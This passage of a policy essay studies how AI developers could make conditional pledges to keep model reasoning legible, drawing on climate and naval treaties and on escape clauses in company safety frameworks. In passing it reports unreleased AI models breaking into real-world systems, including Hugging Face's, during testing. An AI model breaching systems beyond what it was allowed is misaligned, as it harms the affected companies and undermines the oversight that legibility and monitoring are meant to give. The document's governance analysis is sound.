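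Russia used its position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification. It ratified that autumn, and the protocol came into force in February 2005. Yet Russia had little to lose by joining. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and by 2005 they were about 29% lower because its economy had shrunk. This left Russia with spare emission permits to sell, while the threshold still weighted it by its 1990 emissions.

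Canada and Japan also obtained concessions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, recounts that after the US withdrew, the two countries insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Together they had about 12% of the group's 1990 emissions, enough to block the protocol. Barrett concludes that the concessions raised participation but reduced what the agreement achieved. Canada ratified the protocol but still missed its target by a wide margin, even with the concessions.

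The Kyoto Protocol arguably bound the wrong group of countries from the start. During the negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against a deal that left developing countries without commitments. In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015) interpret the vote as a demand for a reciprocal deal. On that view, the United States stayed out partly because China and India could join without cutting their emissions.

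The Paris Agreement had a similar double threshold, but it counted the whole world's emissions, including China's and India's. It met both thresholds within a year, mainly because it required less. Each country chooses its own target, and missing it carries no penalty. Cramton and colleagues compare this to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, which could be perfectly enforced without slowing anyone down. How quickly a pledge gathers signatures is therefore a poor measure of its success. An AI pledge that let each developer define "readable" for itself might also gather signatures quickly.

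The thresholds in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement determined only when each treaty took effect. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not end just because its membership later falls below the threshold, unless its text says otherwise. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the other parties remained bound. A company pledge should state whether the remaining companies stay bound if membership falls below its threshold. Under the three-developer pledge described earlier, any withdrawal voids the pledge.

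### Why the threat to do nothing often fails

That three-developer pledge is also vulnerable to renegotiation. Suppose one developer refuses to sign. The other two can stick to their original terms and get 0 each, or sign a new pledge between themselves and get 2 each. They will be tempted to sign the new one. If the third developer expects this, it will refuse to sign the original pledge and get 6 as an outsider.

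According to the IPCC's summary of the economic literature, the threat to abandon a treaty over a missing member is not credible in the vast majority of cases. Consistent with this, Kyoto's remaining parties went ahead after the largest emitter left. The panel adds that treaties usually end up with more parties than their thresholds require. One country can then stay out without preventing the treaty from taking effect, so the threshold may help countries coordinate but does little to deter free riding.

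If nothing holds the developers to a higher threshold, their group will shrink to the smallest number of members that gain by going ahead. In the developers' example that number is two, whether there are three developers or thirty. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a similar example in which a country keeps 5 by not contributing, and each contribution is worth 2 to every country. Two contributors would get only 4 each, but three would get 6, so a self-enforcing treaty has three members however many countries there are.

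*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties with no outside enforcer can do little when many countries share a resource. How many countries is too many depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) showed that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 countries can sustain it.

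Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, modelled negotiation as a three-stage game to explain why countries set participation thresholds. Countries first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium only some countries sign, and the threshold keeps them in the agreement. Countries that never intend to sign may still support the threshold, because a larger group of signatories gives them more to free-ride on. By the same logic, an AI developer's support for a demanding threshold doesn't show that it will sign.

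The disagreement with the pessimists is largely about whether the parties can go back on a threshold once they have set it. In Carraro and colleagues' model, the threshold stays fixed while countries decide whether to sign. Real governments can write a new treaty the next year, and companies could write a new pledge in an afternoon.

People may be more stubborn than the theory assumes, though. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports an experiment in which players chose the threshold themselves. This worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to take part. When a smaller group would have been enough, players often blocked coalitions that would have made their members better off, probably because they disliked letting others free-ride. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*,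 also found that unanimity was the most effective rule once a group had established it. These results make a unanimous AI pledge somewhat more credible, since a company might really refuse to proceed without a rival. But they also suggest that a pledge that openly exempts some competitors could fail even if it would benefit every signatory.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did more to discourage countries from staying out. Article 16 of the text published by the UN Environment Programme required 11 ratifications for the protocol to take effect, from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The protocol also banned parties from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-parties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement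 Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the market open to the countries outside, until they had little choice but to join.

A variation on the developers' example shows why the threshold and the trade ban worked well together. Refusing the rule is better for a developer by 1, whatever the others do. Suppose there are ten developers, and that signatories deny outsiders something useful, so that an outsider loses 0.3 for each developer that has signed. With three signatories, an outsider loses 0.9 and still prefers to stay out. With four it loses 1.2, so it would rather sign, and each new signature then increases the penalty for the rest. Four is the tipping point. If the pledge takes effect only at four signatures, no developer has to comply before the penalty is large enough to bring in all the others. (This ignores what the penalty costs the signatories themselves.)

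Barrett and Dannenberg interpret Montreal's threshold this way. They also tested penalties of this kind in a laboratory game in which players could link trade to a public good. Some groups could impose the link with one player's vote, while others needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups that needed a majority tried the link less often but succeeded more often when they did, and were better off overall. However, outsiders may retaliate against penalties, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, allowing retaliation makes the link more likely to achieve nothing.

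Barrett (2008) reports that members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose the ban on trade with non-members, because the threat was enough. The protocol also rewarded poorer countries that joined, giving them a slower timetable and money for their costs, about $2.3 billion by mid-2007.

The treaty's design only partly explains its success. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that reasonable substitutes for the chemicals existed and that most countries expected to gain more than they paid, with some influential states expecting to gain enough that they favoured acting alone. Barrett adds that the companies making the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. A legibility rule offers companies no similar commercial benefit. For the treaty, fear that others would not act was probably a bigger obstacle than the temptation to free-ride.

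### The European Union's graded offer

In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020. It also promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

Similar offers had failed before. Barrett recalls that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax that would take effect only if other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it too. They declined, and Europe dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, Europe offered a 15% cut if the others matched it, and ended up accepting 8%. The 30% offer also failed. The Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 produced no binding targets, and in 2012 the EU committed to 20% for Kyoto's second period, with a footnote repeating the offer. It never moved to 30%. Its emissions in 2020 were more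 than 30% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so the higher promise might have cost less than governments feared.

One problem was that governments could measure "comparable" cuts in several ways, including by cost or by emissions per person, and each would have favoured some countries. The obvious measure was an equal percentage cut from the same year, but countries' emissions had changed by very different amounts since 1990. By 2005 the EU's were already almost 8% below their 1990 level, largely because heavy industry had collapsed in its eastern member states, while US emissions were 16% above theirs. To reach 30% below 1990, the EU would have had to cut its 2005 emissions by about 24%, the United States by 40% and Russia by only 2%. At a UN conference in Bali in December 2007, governments agreed that rich countries' efforts should be comparable, without settling how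 to compare them.

The offer also gave other countries little incentive to act. Since the 20% cut was unconditional, a country that refused to match the EU would lose only the benefit of the further 10 points. The EU had also given no schedule for partial responses, such as what it would do if the United States cut by half as much. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies offers that do have a schedule, in which each country promises a basic cut plus an extra amount for every unit that others cut. In theory, these offers can support cooperation, but only if the matching promises are binding. If countries can renege, each goes back to doing what suits it.

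Cramton and colleagues argue for replacing such separate offers with one common commitment, "I will if you will". They illustrate it with a game in which ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it. If the pledges are independent, a selfish player gives nothing. If the referee instead makes everyone pay the lowest amount pledged, pledging $10 can no longer lose a player money, because the others will pay the same amount. If all ten pledge $10, they each end up with $20.

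Conditional commitments work only if everyone pledges the same kind of thing. Kyoto's negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts and couldn't agree on any. Cramton and colleagues propose that countries instead agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach through taxes or tradable permits. For AI, the equivalent would be one limit for every developer, such as a cap on how much computation a model may do between pieces of readable text. A promise to make "comparable" reductions in unreadable reasoning would recreate the argument over Kyoto's 1990 baseline. A developer that already relied heavily on such reasoning could offer a large reduction and still have less readable models than a rival that had never used it.

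Under the lowest-pledge rule, one player who pledges nothing reduces everyone's payment to zero. Cramton and colleagues propose that a coalition of willing countries set the carbon price by a supermajority vote and use payments to bring in poorer countries. In their example of what can happen otherwise, one of ten countries refuses to cooperate. Another will tolerate no free riders, so it leaves too. A third will tolerate one but not two, and so on until all ten have left. They say a common commitment alone would not prevent this, but adding a payment to the first country might.

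### Choosing the group for an AI pledge

The smallest plausible group of signatories for a legibility pledge is the leading US developers, say Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. As with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, few parties could block the pledge, so it would have a good chance of taking effect quickly. The most likely holdout is the company with the most to gain from unreadable reasoning. If *The Information*'s report about Astra is right, that could be OpenAI, although its chief scientist has warned against a race towards such models. The pledge would not cover Chinese developers or other US companies such as Meta. Customers who wanted the cheapest model could switch to them, as heavy industry can move to countries without emission limits. The three signatories could tolerate this as long as their lead over the outsiders outweighed the disadvantage of following the rule.

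Adding Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would cover the competitors that US companies and policymakers say they fear most. But each added company could also block the agreement by refusing to sign. If each company had a 90% chance of signing, independently of the rest, all the companies on a list of three would sign 73% of the time, compared with 43% for a list of eight. The real chances are not independent, since each side might point to the other's refusal, as with the test ban. Companies in both countries might also need their governments' consent, so a dispute over trade or Taiwan could become a reason not to sign.

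An agreement could combine the two lists in stages. The US companies could adopt a modest rule once all three have signed, and commit to a stricter one that starts only when the named Chinese companies join. The EU's experience suggests keeping the first stage small, because the more the US companies give up unconditionally, the less they have left to offer.

A threshold set by share of computing power would not require any particular developer to sign. Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power that counts, and the pledge needs signatories with two-thirds of it. No single developer can block the pledge, because even without the largest the others have 70%. But if the largest refuses, each of the other four has a veto, because losing even the smallest would leave them with only 60%. Russia had the same kind of veto under Kyoto, and all four developers could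 try to exploit theirs. The pledge could also take effect without a very capable company, as long as the signatories had two-thirds of the computing power.

Computing power is also a doubtful measure of whose participation matters. Companies rent it from one another, keep the figures private and use much of it to serve customers rather than to build new models. Worse, a developer that switched to unreadable reasoning might need less computing power, and would then count for less toward the threshold just as its rivals had more reason to worry about it.

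These designs also differ in what happens when a new developer reaches the frontier. Under a fixed list, it is an outsider, as China was in 1964. The signatories could add it to the list and make the pledge depend on its signature, but the newcomer could then end a rule already in force. With a computing threshold recalculated every year, the newcomer's growth would reduce the signatories' share until the pledge lapsed. If the shares were calculated from a fixed year, as in Kyoto and Montreal, the newcomer wouldn't count.

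The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for drawing newcomers in, but it depended on members controlling something outsiders needed. For a new AI developer, that might be advanced chips, rented computing power or large government customers. Governments and cloud companies control most of these, so developers who made a pledge only among themselves would have little to withhold. The naval treaties between the world wars instead let signatories relax their limits if an outsider built beyond them.

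A simpler safeguard is to have the pledge expire after a year or two, so that the signatories have to review the list before they renew. Barrett argues that Kyoto's five-year targets were too short to change what people build, because power stations last for 40 or 50 years. This objection is weaker for AI models, which developers replace far more often, but it would still apply to chips or data centres that a company had designed around unreadable reasoning.

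## Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals do not match them

An escape clause reverses the threshold pledge: the developer restricts itself from the start, and a rival's conduct can lift the restriction.

The difference between an escape clause and a pledge that starts only when rivals join matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Suppose it can't tell whether a competitor still keeps its models' reasoning readable. The pledge lets the developer switch to an unreadable design until it finds out, while the escape clause makes it keep the readable design until it has evidence that the competitor has stopped. An escape clause therefore protects better when companies are secretive, but it also gives each company a reason to conclude that its rivals have dropped the safeguard.

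### OpenAI's clause

The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

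In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

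The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations under the framework. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. No outsider has to agree that the rival has fallen short, and the provision doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared. Critics focused on the short version in OpenAI's announcement, which described the trigger as the release of a high-risk system. Under the framework, a model that a rival has developed but not released could also trigger the provision.

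The framework could also let OpenAI use weaker safeguards without a formal adjustment, so the special duty to announce one would not apply. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could raise that baseline and make weaker safeguards look sufficient.

OpenAI's Astra model tested the framework in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped one kind of training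 for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards when an escape clause would have been most tempting, and neither announcement cited a rival as a reason to do less. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing. Since both companies had failures despite having safeguards, it would be hard to decide whose safeguards are "comparable".

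The provision may not last. OpenAI announced in mid-August that it would revise the framework, though it still used the existing version on 1 September to rate Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Using the escape clause in one document would not release OpenAI from the other.

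### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's promise had exceptions that depended on what rivals did. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would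 also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose introduction describes the old policy as a commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is too strong, given the 2024 footnote. The old policy made restraint the default, and Anthropic would have needed a reason to depart from it.

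The new policy has two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for weapons and logging all critical AI development work inside the company. The other sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if its rivals do not.

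Its main reason was the collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. A board member objected to the company binding itself in advance.

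Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on competitors, in an appendix. In version 3.4, the July 2026 update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they apply in three situations:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
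- *Competitors are careful.* If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay its own work until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

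The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also meets it if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is probably part of the reason.

They also don't cover the situation that prompted the change. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors aren't all careful. One reckless company can therefore release Anthropic from a promise to delay even if several others are careful, just as one holdout can block a pledge that requires unanimity.

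The 2026 appendix also reverses the effect of missing evidence. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic needed grounds to relax its safeguards, but now it must delay only if it has strong or clear evidence. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. AI Lab Watch recommended that a lab making a conditional promise explain how it could get assurance about other labs, but the appendix offers only Anthropic's "best judgment".

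Two companies with this appendix could also wait for each other indefinitely, because each would have to provide strong protections only once the other demonstrably had them. Kalai and colleagues avoided this circularity by making promises depend on other promises rather than on conduct. Anthropic hopes to avoid it by being the first to adopt safety measures that others can check, and in June 2026 it offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

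Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish every new version, but the appendix does not require it to announce that one of the three situations has begun or ended.

### Objections to Anthropic's change

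The timing is one weakness in Anthropic's case. The company acknowledged in February that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. If it had, the 2024 footnote would already have let the company relax its safeguards. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic also reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026).

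A defender could answer that a promise the company would probably break is worse than no promise, because it misleads regulators and rivals. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but every developer already has that freedom. A promise is useful to rivals because it lets them predict what the company will do when it has strong reasons not to stop.

The change was part of a wider retreat. In July 2026 a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It still ranked Anthropic first of the nine companies graded, with a C+.

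Any of Anthropic's rivals could reason the same way, since each can believe that it is more careful than the others and use that belief to justify staying at the frontier whatever the danger. A company that drops a promise may still lose some of its reputation, which is one of the few penalties that a voluntary policy carries.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them. It added that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The framework set no standard of proof for relaxing safeguards and no limit on how far the company could relax them, so it gave rivals a much less clear idea of what to expect than OpenAI's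 clause did.

Meta's dependence on rivals is less obvious because it comes from how the company defines its risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But Meta based its thresholds on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, if a competitor has already released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold, so Meta doesn't need to relax its commitment or announce a change.

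Other companies avoid this by comparing their models with a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to judge whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The baseline in Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's framework, as excerpted by METR, uses a baseline without generative AI. A rival's reckless release then can't make a company's next model look safe, although the company may still decide to respond to it.

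xAI's framework constrains the company less to begin with. It describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and METR found conditions for halting deployment in it but not for halting development. A company with so few fixed duties has little need of an escape clause.

| Company and version | How rivals' conduct affects its duties | Who decides | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones | OpenAI's leadership | Public acknowledgement |
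| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic | Acknowledgement of the overall risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or to match rivals that are all careful | Anthropic | None in the appendix |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on others adopting similar ones | Google DeepMind | None stated |
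| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model may stop Meta's from counting as uniquely dangerous | Meta | None, since no duty formally changes |

No company appears to have formally invoked a clause of this kind. Changing the policy is easier, and all 12 company frameworks that METR compared had provisions for updates. The conditions in OpenAI's clause bind the company only while it keeps the clause, and Anthropic replaced the policy containing its 2024 exception without ever using the exception. Because companies can change their voluntary policies, an escape clause mostly affects how openly they have to explain relaxing their safeguards.

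### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards prevent much less harm once another company has released a similarly dangerous model without them. Suppose a rival's unguarded model would help 100 people who want to build a biological weapon. A second unguarded model might help only three more, who couldn't use the first. The rival's release would then cut the number of people the second company's safeguards stop from 100 to three, but those safeguards would cost just as much to run and annoy just as many legitimate customers.

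This is a reasonable argument about misuse, because a malicious user needs only one unguarded model. It is strongest when the rival has let anyone download its model, since nobody can then take it back. If the rival could still repair its safeguards, the developer's restraint matters more, because malicious users could otherwise use the developer's unguarded model after the repair.

The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for AI systems that might escape human control. Suppose each inadequately monitored system has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 2% with one such system, almost 4% with two, and 9.6% with five. A rival's dangerous system does not make the developer's own system safer. Legibility rules mainly guard against loss of control, so marginal risk is a poor reason to abandon them when a rival does.

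A developer could still argue that it must drop readable reasoning to keep up. Anthropic made this kind of argument in 2026, saying that restraint itself does harm by handing the lead to someone worse, whereas the marginal-risk argument is that relaxing does little harm. Anthropic's argument depends on how much restraint slows the developer or raises its costs, and on whether the developer would use the lead better.

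Both arguments become dangerous if every company accepts them. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five systems, one developer has stopped monitoring and the other four have not. Each of the four could decide that stopping too would not meaningfully increase the total risk, since it would add just under two percentage points. If all four stop, one company's breach has led every company to drop the safeguard, and the total risk rises from 2% to 9.6%.

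OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the offending rival sets no minimum level of safety, so it slows a mutual lowering of safeguards but does not prevent it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and a rival drops from 10 to 4. OpenAI could then go down to 5. If the rival drops to 2 to regain its advantage, OpenAI could go down to 3.

### Whether a threat to match can prevent the first breach

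An escape clause might still help if it discourages companies from breaking the rule first. In the earlier three-developer example, each developer gets 5 when all three follow the rule. A developer that breaks it gets 6 while the others comply, and 0 once they break it too. If these are quarterly figures and the others take a year to discover the breach, the developer gains 4 over that year compared with complying, then loses 5 in every later quarter. A company that expects the competition to continue for years would therefore do better to comply, even if its rivals are slow to notice a breach.

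That calculation assumes that a developer that cheats will still care about its rivals' restraint when they respond. It can ignore their response if it expects a year's lead to settle the race, or if it never valued their safeguards, perhaps because it thinks the dangers are imaginary. The threat is useful mainly against companies that are worried about AI but tempted by an advantage.

The marginal-risk argument instead assumes that the breach has already happened and that the developer's response won't affect what anyone else does. Before a breach, a developer may want its rivals to believe that it will match them, but once one has happened, it may find that matching would only add to the danger. Rivals may foresee this and doubt that it would match them.

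The conditions that limit the harm OpenAI's clause can do also make it a weak threat to rivals. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards but didn't promise to. It may adjust them only where the overall risk would hardly change, so a rival with weaker safeguards would face little extra danger. The rival might lose some of its cost advantage, but OpenAI would still have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

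### The naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included a clause of this kind. The treaty limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy didn't accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 therefore let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that new construction by an outsider had materially affected its national security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

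Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The increase applied only to destroyers, and the treaty's other limits stayed in force until they expired at the end of that year.

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936 without Japan, which had walked out of the talks. The treaty replaced limits on total tonnage with limits on the size of individual ships. A battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

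Japan refused to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States fitted 16-inch guns to its next battleships. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its own and kept them to avoid delay. It had complied with the stricter limit before knowing whether that limit would last, and a developer takes the same risk under any escape clause.

The treaty also had a clause that let signatories depart from its limits if an outsider built ships beyond them. A signatory first had to notify the others, specify the departure it proposed and consult them for up to three months to try to keep the departure small. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships over 35,000 tons. When Japan declined to say, they invoked the clause, and that June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Britain announced that it would stay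 at 40,000 for the time being.

The three governments were right to be suspicious. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and it kept the ship's real size secret for years. A standard like OpenAI's would have required the governments to "rigorously confirm" the breach before responding, which they couldn't have done. Instead, they treated Japan's refusal to answer as reason enough. Under a legibility agreement, a company's refusal of an inspection could also be reason enough to respond, although the company might have innocent reasons to protect its designs.

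The threat to match did not deter Japan. Its planners wanted ships that could beat a larger American fleet, and they expected the United States to be reluctant to build ships too wide for the Panama Canal. After Japan's breach, the three signatories raised only one limit, by a fixed amount. They kept the 16-inch limit on guns and the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines until war broke out in September 1939.

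That was only 15 months after the new battleship limit, so the treaty was never tested for long. The treaty was also easier to keep because battleships took several years to build, so a navy lost little during three months of consultation. An AI developer might lose more by waiting that long if a rival's new design let it train a better model in the meantime.

Still, the naval negotiators had a procedure for agreeing on a new limit when one failed, which the AI companies' clauses lack. OpenAI's clause ties its safeguards to what the least careful rival does, and Anthropic's appendix contains no duty to delay once a careless rival has caught up. A legibility rule could instead specify a second limit in advance. If a rival abandoned readable reasoning, the rule might allow signatories twice as much computation between pieces of readable text, but not an unlimited amount.

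## What AI companies and their staff promised in 2026

Under the clauses in company policies, each developer watches its rivals and decides alone. During 2026, executives and employees began to talk about slowing down together. Between May and December, these discussions produced a draft pledge for researchers, a conditional offer from Anthropic, a mass petition, two essays by Anthropic's chief executive and an agreement at the White House. None had all five parts of a conditional commitment: a restriction, a group, a trigger, a check and terms of release.

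### The pledge for researchers

The May proposal for AI researchers came closest to a commitment that takes effect only when rivals also commit. Each signatory would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months once N researchers at each frontier lab had signed. The draft left both numbers open. It provisionally listed seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

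Requiring signatures at every lab protects each company from losing staff while its rivals keep theirs, but it gives the staff of each lab a veto. Requiring the same number from each lab would affect small labs more. If the threshold were 100, a lab with 400 researchers would lose a quarter of them and a lab with 2,000 would lose 5%. A percentage of each lab's researchers would be fairer, but the organisers would need staff numbers that companies may not publish.

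A website would show running totals for each lab under a code letter, so that signatories could tell when the trigger was near and prepare for it. The organisers would have to confirm that each signatory worked at a lab, but the proposer knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The draft had no procedure for checking whether people had stopped work. The stoppage would end after the agreed number of months, and anyone who left their lab before it began would withdraw their pledge.

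Signatories could lose a lot once the stoppage began. Foreign researchers on some US work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse. A walkout also does less to slow a lab as AI takes over more of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, though people still chose most of the research directions.

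### Anthropic's June offer

In a June essay for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and safety research could keep up. They wrote that if systems existed to verify such a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

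The offer therefore has two conditions, and the first is far from being met. Favaro and Clark explained that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that a developer that secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as proof that verification is possible in principle, but added that such arrangements took decades to build. The Institute promised to help develop the systems that a credible pause would need.

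Favaro and Clark left most other terms of the offer unspecified. They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country, but they named none. They gave no length for the pause and no measure of how far Anthropic would slow down. They also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but their offer specifies none of these.

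The second condition depends on what rivals do rather than what they sign, so developers that all made this offer could wait for each other indefinitely, as with the appendix to Anthropic's policy. The word "expect" weakens the offer further because it makes the pause a forecast, which a company can get wrong without breaking a promise.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a single lab could pause alone immediately, but argued that this would accomplish much less, because it would change who the front-runner was without starting the wider discussion they wanted. Anthropic had made a similar argument in February when it replaced its old promise to pause.

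### A petition that binds nobody

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, starts from the same problem, which is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

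None of the signatories promised to do anything. Signing doesn't require researchers to change their work, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would sign the May pledge. Even so, signing felt risky to some. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous.

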